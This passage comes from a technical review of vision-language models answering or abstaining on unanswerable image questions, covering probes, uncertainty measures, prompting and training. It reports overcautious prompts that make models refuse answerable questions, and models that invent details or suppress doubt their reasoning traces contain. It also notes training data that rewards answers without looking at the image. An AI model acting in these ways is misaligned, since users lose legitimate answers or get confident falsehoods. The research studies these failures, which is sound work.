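This is the strongest evidence that a prompt's wording can override visual information in a VLM, but the experiment only covered copying a false detail. It did not test whether the same heads make a model choose a label for a volcano or offer a reading of an illegible sign. It also doesn't show that instruction tuning caused this behavior, because the team did not examine the models before tuning.

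*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) compares VLMs that received identical training on images and differ only in how their underlying language models were tuned beforehand. The study measures hallucination, but the same comparison with unanswerable questions would show directly how this tuning affects abstention.

### Weak vision, expectations and missing knowledge

A model may also answer wrongly because it can't see well enough to notice the problem. Weak vision can't fully explain the counting results, since the models had counted every picture correctly, but it makes the prompt more influential. With two to four objects, the models went along with the wrong number in roughly 20 to 40% of cases. With more than four, the rate approached 80 to 90%, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

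When asked a neutral question, the models also gave the true number a lower probability as the number of objects rose. In Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, this probability correlated moderately with whether the model later went along with the prompt (0.37 and 0.46), but in LLaVA-OneVision the correlation was only 0.1. Weak vision and obedience can therefore both be part of the explanation. An instruction has the most influence on images that the model is already unsure about, which are often the ones that call for abstention.

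Expectations about the world can have a similar effect without any pressure from the prompt, as when a VLM calls a blurred eagle on a pirate's shoulder a parrot. Training may strengthen this reliance on text. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) examined roughly 263,000 image and video questions that developers use to train VLMs. GPT-5-mini answered 31% of them correctly from the text alone. Some were probably lucky guesses, but a VLM trained on such questions can earn a reward without looking at the image or video.

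But expectations can't explain why the model gave two different answers about the same picture of random lines. The model's knowledge of heart traces was the same both times, and only the prompt had changed.

Missing knowledge remains the better explanation for the galaxies, where the rejection line barely helped. Even a model that tends to abstain when it detects ambiguity will fail if it can't tell which images are ambiguous. The effect of a rejection line is therefore a rough way to tell the causes apart. If the line makes a model abstain on the right images, the model had enough information and the original prompt was making it less likely to abstain. If the line makes no difference, the model may lack the information or may not be following the line.

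### Why permission to abstain works

Wang and Nalisnick acknowledge that a rejection line works only if the model follows instructions, since the line is itself an instruction. Their remedy is simple because it relies on the same tendency they blame for the false answers.

If this is right, models that follow instructions poorly should benefit less from being told to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found this in three of OpenAI's older language models. The prompt gave the models no supporting information and told them to abstain if they lacked it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62%. In a separate test, the same kind of instruction led the two stronger models to decline 10% of the questions they could have answered, so a model that follows such an instruction may also abstain too often.

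In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three recent models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it was using the random word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". On ordinary multiple-choice questions, which already had four options, adding "Unknown" changed very little.

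Ling and colleagues conclude that models often imitate the form of abstention when they could have answered, but most of the abstentions they tested could have reflected real uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option from the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% of them right. Guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50%. If the models could answer some of the questions and guessed on the rest, they could answer only about 32% of them, because 32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%.

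The other third is still a considerable loss, and adding "unknown" to a list of image labels could cause a similar one. Ling and colleagues report that the effect emerges through instruction tuning and is weaker in larger models. So instruction tuning can make a model abstain too readily when the prompt offers that option and answer too readily when it doesn't.

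## What models register internally and do not say

A model that confidently misreads a distant sign may have detected nothing wrong with the image, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. Better vision would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. On VAD-R, models usually recognised unanswerable questions when prompted to judge whether they could be answered, but the prompt itself may have led them to check. Researchers have to examine a model's internal activations or measure how much its answers vary to learn whether it registers missing evidence while it is simply answering.

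### Finding a direction for answerability

Each layer of a language model computes an activation, a list of numbers, for every token. He and Chen recorded the activation of the prompt's last token, just before the model writes its first word, at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They gave each model 1,226 VAD-R questions whose answerability they knew. Each model received every question twice, once alone (the direct prompt) and once with a request to judge whether it could be answered (the judging prompt).

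To build a linear probe, they averaged the activations for the answerable questions, did the same for the unanswerable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction **d** that points from "unanswerable" towards "answerable". The score of a new question with activation **h** is

z = (**h** − **c**) · **d** ÷ σ,

where **c** is the midpoint between the two averages and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

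Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for answerable questions and (1, 1) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint is (2.5, 3). Subtracting the midpoint from a new question's activation of (3.5, 4) gives (1, 1). The question's score before dividing by σ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is positive and therefore on the answerable side.

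He and Chen then projected activations from the direct prompt onto the direction learned from the judging prompt. On 326 further questions, the resulting scores separated answerable from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 90.0% for the 3B model and 94.0% for the 7B model. Activations from the judging prompt, projected onto the same direction, did only slightly better, at 92.0% and 94.5%. The activations therefore distinguished the two kinds of question almost as well without a prompt about answerability, although the models declined fewer than one in five of the unanswerable questions.

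The probe can't have relied much on the question's wording alone or the photograph alone, because classifiers given only one of them did no better than chance on VAD-R's test questions. The figures probably overstate the probe's performance a little, since He and Chen compared the layers on the same 326 questions. They also measured the direct-prompt activations relative to those activations' own midpoint, so the result shows that the two prompts share a direction, but not that one fixed threshold would work for both.

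### Information the model may not use

A probe can extract information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to generate its answer. This probe was trained on 1,226 labelled examples to find a direction in the activations, and the model's later layers may give that direction little weight.

The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with missing evidence. About half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions concern details that are too small or too low in resolution. A model could represent that an object is tiny without representing that its parts are impossible to count.

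He and Chen tested whether changing the internal score would change behaviour. They fine-tuned the 3B model to decide whether to answer. In one version, they added a second objective that pushed the model's score under the direct prompt towards the original model's score under the judging prompt. That version made the correct decision 77.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% without the second objective, a difference of two questions out of 300. The second objective had a small weight in training, and fine-tuning had already taught the model to abstain fairly often, so the test may understate the score's influence. The result still counts against the idea that a model abstains whenever its answerability score is low enough.

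The size and direction of the shift in activations suggest a reason. At the last layer of the original 3B model, switching from the direct prompt to the judging prompt moved the average activation by 10.3 units along the answerability direction and by 91.1 units at right angles to it. Much of the larger shift may occur because the judging prompt gives the model a different task and calls for a "yes" or "no" answer.

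The information does reach the model's output layer. He and Chen also tested an existing method, LVLM-LP, which trains a classifier on the scores the model gives every word in its vocabulary as a possible first word. It detected VAD-R's unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 90.7% for the 3B model and 95.8% for the 7B model. Small differences across thousands of these scores can indicate that evidence is missing even when the top-scoring word begins an answer.

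However, this classifier worked much less well on other datasets. With the 3B model, its AUROC fell to 57.1% on TUBench and 55.5% on UNK-VQA, barely better than guessing. Both datasets include altered questions or images, unlike VAD-R. The classifier may have learned what unanswerable questions in VAD-R have in common, or the model may register other kinds of missing evidence differently.

### Does the signal carry over?

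A probe trained on videos with a wall in front of the action could succeed just by detecting walls. Pramono and colleagues guarded against this by training each probe on one kind of unanswerable case in *TRAPSBench* and testing it on another. The four kinds were videos with a wall, videos that stopped early, and impossible questions about intact videos from each of the two scene types. A wall detector would fail on the videos that stopped early, which have no wall.

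This gives twelve combinations of training and test data for each model. The team tested all twelve on Qwen3-VL-8B, then repeated the experiment with only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, each paired with its answerable counterpart. They did the same with two other open models. The table gives AUROC, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Model | Average, all cases | Average, only cases it answered wrongly | Best combination, all cases | Worst combination, all cases |
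|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 77% | 91% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 66% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 80% | 79% | 100% | 52% |

The third column is the most important because it covers cases where the models had given an unsupported answer. The probes still worked fairly well on these cases, so they added information beyond what the models wrote.

The signal generalizes better across some kinds of missing evidence than others. Qwen3-VL's worst result came from a probe trained on impossible questions about scenes such as tumbling dice and tested on impossible questions about the scenes used for the wall videos. When the team left out the cases where the model had abstained, the probe's AUROC was 51%, about chance. Each figure comes from the layer that did best on the test data for that combination of training and test questions, so a probe with a layer fixed in advance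 would do somewhat worse.

Pramono and colleagues also found that adding or subtracting such a direction during generation changed how often the models abstained. This is better evidence that the signal can affect behaviour than any probe result.

Sometimes the doubt can be found without a probe. The team examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models and found that 87 to 99% described things that weren't in the video. For models with a reasoning mode, 17 to 24% of the reasoning traces contained doubt that the final answer left out. Written doubt was most common in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, yet on the impossible questions about scenes like the tumbling dice, that version abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning. At least three-quarters of the traces contained no written doubt, so reading them would miss most of these failures.

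### Caption diversity

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. Wang and Nalisnick proposed a measure that needs only the model's text. They asked each model to describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A separate language model turned each caption into a vector, so that captions with similar meanings had similar vectors. The caption diversity is

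1 − (mean cosine similarity over all pairs of captions).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Twenty captions form 190 pairs.

Suppose a model gives three captions for a noisy photograph: "a cat on a sofa", "a tabby lying on a couch" and "a grainy abstract pattern". Suppose also that the similarity is 0.9 between the first two captions, 0.2 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the second and third. The mean similarity is 0.4, so the diversity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the third caption had also described a cat and all three similarities were 0.9, the diversity would be 0.1.

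Caption diversity rose with the level of noise in all six models, and with the other kinds of damage too. It was also higher for images the models rejected than for images they labelled. The caption prompt didn't mention labels or ambiguity, so the models were apparently uncertain about these pictures even without a rejection line. Caption diversity stayed flat on the disputed galaxies, where the rejection line had barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick therefore suggest using caption diversity to predict, without labelled data, whether a model will abstain on the right images.

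Caption diversity is a plausible warning of ambiguity, but not of anomalies or missing evidence, because it describes the image alone. If 20 captions of a photograph all describe a zebra, they don't show whether any of the offered labels fits the photograph. Captions of a clear street scene also don't show whether it contains the evidence for one particular question.

Caption diversity also partly measures wording. "A cat on a sofa" and "a tabby lying on a couch" mean nearly the same thing but have different vectors, so the diversity is above zero even when the captions agree. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to uncertainty measures that average the distances between all pairs of answers. The effect distorts comparisons between images only if it is larger for some images than for others, which it probably is. A clear picture of a crowded market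 gives a captioner more to mention than a clear picture of a cup, so its captions will probably vary more.

### When every answer is the same

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If a share pₖ of the sampled answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and largest if they are evenly divided among many meanings. With natural logarithms, ten answers of "pouch" have an entropy of 0, and five of "pouch" and five of "bag" have an entropy of 0.69.

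Entropy across repeated answers reveals a model's uncertainty only if that uncertainty makes the answers vary. In an example from Huy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL called a pictured bag a "pouch" every time, so the entropy was zero even though the answer was wrong. They argue that the model's representation of an image can favor one answer so strongly that randomness in choosing words doesn't change it.

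To test this, they took images that the model had answered questions about incorrectly and converted each visual token in the last layer into probabilities over the model's vocabulary. If those probabilities were concentrated on a few words, they counted the visual representation as confident. They compared the most confident fifth of the images with the least confident fifth. Since every answer was wrong, a good measure of uncertainty should have been high for both groups, but semantic entropy was high only for the less confident group.

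Their remedy is to change the image slightly and leave the question alone. They add light random noise to make ten versions of the picture, sample one answer for each, and group the answers by meaning. One answer represents each group. The uncertainty is

Σ wⱼ wₖ d(pⱼ, pₖ), summed over all j ≠ k,

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k and d is the difference in meaning between two groups' representative answers. Suppose six answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket", with invented distances of 0.5 between pouch and bag, 0.6 between pouch and pocket, and 0.8 between bag and pocket. The uncertainty is 2 × (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.8) = 0.30. The factor of 2 is there because the sum counts each pair in both orders.

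The table shows how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones, by AUROC.

| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | With a noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2% | 78.3% |
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | Gemma3-4B | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| VILP (pictures that contradict expectations) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| VILP (pictures that contradict expectations) | Gemma3-4B | 66.0% | 66.5% |
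| VLMs Are Biased (misleading pictures) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.8% | 82.6% |
| VLMs Are Biased (misleading pictures) | Gemma3-4B | 70.0% | 77.6% |

The gain was large in most cases, but Gemma3 gained almost nothing on VILP. Most of the improvement on A-OKVQA came from adding noisy images. Adding them to ordinary semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 70.2% to 76.1%, and the new formula added about two points more.

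Other methods also rephrase the question. Huy and colleagues oppose this because a model's answers may then vary with the wording rather than with what is unclear in the image. They combined several paraphrases with several noisy images and grouped the answers by meaning. With Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54% of the answers in a group came from its most common paraphrase and 39% from its most common noisy image, so the answers depended more on the wording than on the noise. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because they deliberately kept the noise slight and did not match the paraphrases to it in strength.

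Huy and colleagues claim that the method measures visual ambiguity, but this is less clear. VILP's pictures contradict what a model expects but may be clear to a person, and the scores measure whether an answer is wrong, not whether the image supports one. Adding noise only outside the objects named in the question and answer still gave an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 71.1% for the same formula without noise and 79.1% for noise on the objects alone. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing parts of the picture that should hardly matter.

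Noise could also have the opposite effect and make a model repeat the expected wrong answer more consistently. Vankadaru and DuTell found that models rely more on expectation when an image is less clear. Some models shrink the image first, which removes much of the noise, so anyone using this method would need to check that the noise survives.

The same problem may explain the flat caption diversity on the galaxies. If a model's representation of a disputed galaxy is confident, its captions will agree no matter how many times it is prompted. Wang and Nalisnick attribute the result to missing knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has never learned which features astronomers argue about is unlikely to represent them as uncertain.

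On VAD-R's test questions, semantic entropy, which is computed from repeatedly sampled answers, detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 69% for both Qwen2.5-VL models. This was far below the 91% and 96% of the classifier trained on first-word scores. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled VAD-R questions. Still, the first-word scores evidently contain a good deal of information about answerability that is not reflected in how much the sampled answers vary.

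### Answers that may not depend on the image

Asadi and colleagues suspected that a model might ignore an image it is given and use the same process as when it describes a missing one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

They asked each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the reply without the image pointed out that the image was missing, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They set the remaining cases aside. Since an easy question might produce one label and a hard question the other, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times and looked for images where different wordings led to different labels. A probe trained on such pairs can't succeed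 by recognising the topic alone.

A linear probe on activations from the main pathway between layers identified the label 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen on three benchmarks combined, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words in the replies reached 65% and 52%. The activations therefore contained some information that the wording of the replies did not, but the probe's advantage was only seven to nine percentage points.

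A second probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did much better, with 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. This result is hard to interpret because the label also comes from comparing those two conditions. A model's activations are likely to differ more when its reply points out that the image is missing than when it gives the same reply both times, and the probe could be detecting only that difference.

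Even the first probe may have picked up the wording of the questions. Some paraphrases may make a model more likely to detect a missing image, and the activations contain information about the question. The comparison classifier received only the replies, so it does not rule this out. The label is also an imperfect sign that a model did not use the picture, since a model that did use it may give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

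Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it builds a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. They point to the medical benchmark VQA-RAD, where their probes usually did best. GPT-5-mini classified about 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies as requiring the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. If the text contained too little information to guess from, something else must have produced the matching answers. They present this as a hypothesis, and chance could also explain the matches because many VQA-RAD questions have only two possible answers.

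### Conflict, ignorance and sets of answers

A single uncertainty score can fail to distinguish between different causes of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain whether a picture shows a cat or a dog because the picture contains strong signs of both, or because it contains no useful signs at all. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, 2026) separates these cases, calling the first conflict and the second ignorance. The method treats features in the model's output layer as evidence for or against an answer and combines them using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that allows some belief to be left unassigned.

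Suppose, as a simplified example, that one piece of evidence supports "cat" with a strength of 0.8 and another supports "dog" with 0.8, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. When the theory combines them, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the uncommitted part is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both strengths are only 0.1, the conflict is 0.01 and the uncommitted part is 0.81. "Cat" and "dog" are equally well supported in both cases, so a measure based only on the balance between them could not distinguish the two.

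Huang found that hallucinations were associated with high conflict, and failures on out-of-distribution inputs with high ignorance. If this holds up, the two measures could help decide how a model should respond, for example by naming two candidates when conflict is high and abstaining when ignorance is high. The method needs no training and only one pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs many answers, but it requires access to the model's output layer. It improved AUROC over strong alternatives by up to 10.5% in relative terms, so a score of 70% would rise to at most about 77%.

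*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* uses conformal prediction, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of answers. The method sets a probability threshold using questions with known answers. Suppose the model gave the right option at least 12% on nine out of ten of those questions. For a new question, the method then returns every option with at least 12%, and the set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time. The set has one member if the model gives four options 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, and three members if it gives them 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%.

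The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold and one of the options is right. An anomalous image violates the second condition because none of the offered labels is correct. A large set of labels is a reasonable signal to abstain on an ambiguous image, but a small set doesn't prove that any label fits.

### Whether larger models register more

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* and the medical study by Fazla and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether larger models estimate their uncertainty better. The studies of internal signals can't resolve this, because most of them used small models. Huy and colleagues tested models with four to eight billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

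In VAD-R's one comparison within a model family, the probe's AUROC was four percentage points higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for the 3B model, and the first-word classifier's was five points higher, but semantic entropy did not improve. The larger model's activations contained a clearer signal even though its sampled answers were no more informative. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only two sizes.

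Ben-Levi and colleagues found their signal in models with 2 and 32 billion parameters and conclude that it isn't limited to one scale. Their main probe was less accurate on the larger model, but the models come from different families and had different amounts of data, so the drop is weak evidence that size affects accuracy.

Pramono and colleagues expect that changing how models produce output will help more than scaling them up, and their behavioural results give this some support. They score models by multiplying accuracy on answerable questions by the difference between abstention recall and the rate of needless abstention. A model with 70% accuracy, 40% recall and 5% needless abstention would score 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. As with dual accuracy, a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

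When the prompt didn't mention abstention, larger or newer models were not reliably better at expressing doubt. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.018 and versions of the full GPT-5 scored between 0.057 and 0.126, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of all, 0.292, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.224) and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.199). The team could probe only open models, with at most eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the larger or newer models registered more doubt internally than the others.

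## Prompting, training and steering models to abstain

Many models detect that evidence is missing but answer anyway, so getting them to abstain doesn't always require improving their vision. Developers can change the prompt, retrain the model, or steer it by altering its internal activations while it runs. All three methods also tend to make models abstain more often on answerable questions, so each is worth using only if the errors it prevents matter more than the good answers it removes.

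### When caution in the prompt goes too far

Adding a rejection line to the prompt is the easiest remedy. It worked well on noisy photographs, and Pramono and colleagues' guided prompt raised the recall of flagship models while causing very few needless refusals. A line that only permits abstention may be enough for a strong model that can detect the problem. Prompts that urge caution more forcefully can do much more harm.

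Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three open models a "safety-constrained" instruction. It told the models to be "safe and cautious", to avoid unsupported claims and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. It was not about harmful requests. They sampled 2,000 questions from each of three standard benchmarks: VQAv2 and GQA, which ask general questions about photographs, and POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The table shows how often the models abstained without and with the instruction.

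| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

These benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions with known answers, so nearly all of these abstentions look needless. Some probably weren't abstentions, because Gupta and Chakraborty identified them by searching the replies for phrases such as "not visible" and "unclear". In one of their examples, when asked whether there was a car in the image, Qwen3-VL normally answered "No", but under the cautious instruction it answered "Not visible". The second reply counts as an abstention, although most users would read it as a "no".

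Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models could still answer the questions they abstained on. They subtracted the average activation when a model answered from the average when it abstained, and called the difference the refusal direction. They then removed this direction from the activations while leaving the cautious instruction in place. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Most of the answers it had been withholding were correct, since its right answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%.

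The results on the other two benchmarks are less favourable. On GQA, right answers rose by 10 percentage points and wrong ones by 13. On POPE, they rose by 27 and 30 points, which is about what guessing "yes" or "no" would produce. Either many of Qwen3-VL's abstentions had been justified, or the intervention made its answers worse. The claim that models identify the answer but abstain anyway is therefore well supported for VQAv2, but not for GQA or POPE.

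Gupta and Chakraborty also measured how much the score of a reply's first word changed when they heavily blurred the image. The score still depended on the image when the model abstained. But the first word is then normally part of the refusal, so this shows that the image influenced the decision to refuse, not that the model knew the answer.

Their experiment has no set of unanswerable questions, so it measures the harm caution does but not the benefit. *Dr. No* tests both. The researchers told LLaVA-1.6 7B not to guess and to respond "unanswerable" if, for example, a key object was missing. On UNK-VQA, the model's abstention recall rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. On MM-UPD's questions with unsuitable options, the same prompt raised recall from 65.3% to 87.2%, while accuracy on the ordinary versions fell only from 78.8% to 73.8%.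 A developer needs to test such a prompt on both answerable and unanswerable questions from the intended application, because its wording doesn't show how well it will work.

More detailed guidance greatly helps some models. Kim and colleagues told models when to correct a premise, express uncertainty or refuse. The table shows the share of KoNA's compound questions that each model handled correctly, averaged over all five categories. These categories include unsafe requests and impossible tasks as well as missing evidence. The last column gives the results for two small models that Kim and colleagues later trained.

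| Model | Default prompt | With guidance | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 10% | 8% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11% | 16% | 87% |
| InternVL3-78B | 23% | 45% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34% | 79% | – |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 60% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 77% | – |

The two small models gained little or nothing from guidance but improved a great deal with training. Adding "Let's think step by step" alone changed every model's average by at most two points.

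### Training on answerable and unanswerable pairs

A model trained only on unanswerable questions can learn to refuse every question. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one. Its dataset has about 178,000 questions on 95,800 images.

They made the pairs in two ways. For some, they found the object that a question depended on, masked it and used an image-editing model to fill the gap with plausible background. The question can then be answered from the original photograph but not from the edited one. For the others, they gave GPT-4 a detailed caption and asked it to write one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same image. The unanswerable questions need outside knowledge, are too complex to answer exactly, ask about the future or the past, or are ambiguous.

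Both methods have weaknesses. Edited photographs may contain traces that reveal which questions are unanswerable. Chandu and colleagues checked for this by also removing irrelevant objects from photographs whose questions stayed answerable, and performance hardly changed. In the caption pairs, the image is the same but the wording differs, so a model might learn to recognise unanswerable questions from the wording alone. The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers inspected about 6,000 test examples made by editing and discarded roughly 1,200 as invalid. The researchers did not inspect the training examples this way, so a similar share of the edited ones may be wrong.

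Chandu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, an older open model, on the new data. Its accuracy on their test set rose from 63.9% to 78.6%, and its F1 for abstaining rose from 66% to 85%. Rejecting the original model's low-confidence answers reached only 66.9% accuracy. Preference training, which showed the model a better and a worse answer to each question, reached 69.3%.

They also fine-tuned the model on LRV-Instruction, the dataset Liu, Lin and colleagues had used to teach a VLM to contradict false statements about an image. Accuracy fell to 55.9%, below that of the model without fine-tuning. Learning to correct false statements apparently doesn't teach a model to admit that an image lacks the evidence for an answer.

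How much performance on ordinary questions dropped depended on what else was in the training data. The table shows accuracy on UNK-VQA, which contains unanswerable questions, and the score on VQAv2, which tests ordinary ones.

| Model and training data | UNK-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat, no further training | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, paired data only | 60.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, paired and ordinary data | 59.7% | 77.3% |
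| LLaVA-1.5 7B, ordinary data only | 36.6% | 76.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, paired data only | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, paired and ordinary data | 49.1% | 77.4% |

LLaVA scored 27 points lower on VQAv2 when instruction-tuned on only the paired data than when tuned on ordinary data. Mixing the two removed this loss and kept the gain in abstention. Half of the paired data is answerable, so balancing answerable and unanswerable questions was not enough to protect the model's general ability. The training data also needed a wide range of ordinary tasks.

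LLaVA abstained at the right times more often after training on a mix of ordinary and paired data than after ordinary training alone, but its confidence in its replies was no more reliable. Its calibration error on questions that call for abstention was 0.62 after ordinary training, 0.41 with the paired data alone and 0.64 with both.

### Rewarding an admission

KoNA's compound questions require a model to decline one part of a request and answer the rest. Kim and colleagues trained two small models to do this. They first fine-tuned them on 1,200 examples with good responses: 1,000 compound questions, 100 single questions that call for a refusal or correction, and 100 fully answerable questions. They then used reinforcement learning on 100 more questions, 80 of them compound and 20 answerable. The model wrote several responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards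 more likely.

GPT-5-mini judged each response. The reward was 0 if the model mishandled the part of the request that called for a refusal or correction. If it handled that part well, the reward was 1 when the rest of the answer was also good and 0.7 when the rest contained a factual error. For example, if a user asks for the shape of a jar and the brand on its illegible label, a response that declines to name the brand gets 1 if it describes the jar correctly and 0.7 if it doesn't. A response that invents a brand gets 0, even if it describes the jar correctly.

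This penalizes an invented brand much more than a wrong description. It might also encourage blanket refusals, since a model that declined both parts could still earn 0.7 if the judge counted the missing description as an error. The fully answerable examples should discourage such refusals, and Kim and colleagues report that the model largely maintained its accuracy on fully answerable questions and its performance on general benchmarks.

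After training, InternVL3-2B correctly handled 88% of both single and compound questions about hidden details, up from 27% and 22%. On claims that a picture can't verify, its score rose from 18% to 85% for single questions and from 12% to 93% for compound ones. These figures may overstate the improvement a user would notice, because the same two models wrote the training and test questions, and GPT-5-mini both gave the rewards and scored the test. However, human reviewers agreed with GPT-5-mini on about 95% of a sample of judgements, so the gains are unlikely to be mostly an artefact of its scoring.

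OpenAI used a related incentive for GPT-5. According to its system card, the company gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Such a reward offsets the usual incentive to guess if the developer knows which tasks are impossible. That is easy to know when the developer has deleted the image, but much harder when a photograph is only blurred.

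GPT-5 Thinking invented far fewer answers about missing charts than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The improvement didn't last, since GPT-5.2 again invented answers in most cases. A developer who relies on this kind of training has to repeat the test with every new version.

### Choosing before writing

Pushing Qwen2.5-VL's internal answerability score towards the right value had barely changed its behaviour, so He and Chen developed Rep2Act, which trains the model to commit to a decision first. The model outputs A for "answer" or U for "unanswerable", then a short rationale, then its reply. When asked for the number on a distant billboard, the trained model output U, wrote that the sign was too far away and out of focus, and declined to give a number.

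Two estimates determine the decision. One comes from a small classifier that reads the activations of several later layers, and the other from the scores that the model gives to the tokens A and U. If the classifier puts the probability of A at P₁ and the token scores put it at P₂, the combined estimate is

αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂,

and the model answers if this is at least 0.5. For the 3B model, α is 0.5. If P₁ is 0.3 and P₂ is 0.6, the combined estimate is 0.45 and the model abstains.

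During training, one penalty widens the gap between the two token scores. For an answerable question, it is

max(0, 1 − (score of A − score of U)).

If the scores for an answerable question are 2.4 for A and 2.0 for U, the model makes the right choice, but the penalty is still 0.6 because the gap is only 0.4. For an unanswerable question, the two scores swap roles. A second penalty keeps the text consistent with the decision by requiring the correct rationale and reply to be more probable after the correct token than after the wrong one, so that a model that has chosen U doesn't give a number anyway.

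The original 3B model made the right decision on 56.7% of VAD-R's test questions. Training it without either penalty raised this to 73.0%, with one penalty to about 78%, and with both to 86.3%. The 7B model's score rose from 59.3% to 88.7%.

For the 3B model, abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined) rose from 13.3% to 86.0%, while the share of answerable questions it attempted fell from 100% to 86.7%. On a test with 150 questions of each kind, the model correctly abstained on 109 more questions and needlessly abstained on 20 more. A version fine-tuned on short answers and short refusals, without a rationale or a decision token, changed much less, attempting 98% of the answerable questions but declining only 28% of the unanswerable ones.

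Accuracy on three standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point for either model. The 3B model declined 13% of answerable VAD-R questions, which is a better guide to the loss of useful answers in difficult cases.

Rep2Act's rationale also has a practical benefit. LVLM-LP, the classifier based on first-word scores, can trigger a refusal by inserting "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and letting the original model finish the sentence. With the 3B model, this method correctly decided whether to answer 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its responses were correct in content, compared with 30.0% for the original model. For the billboard, its refusal gave the reason that there was no blue billboard in the picture, so a user who believed this would have no reason to take a closer photograph.

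### Steering features tied to abstaining

*Dr. No* changes the model's activations as the model processes the prompt, without changing its parameters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In LLaVA-1.6 7B, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 32,768 features, each corresponding to a direction in which the activation can move.

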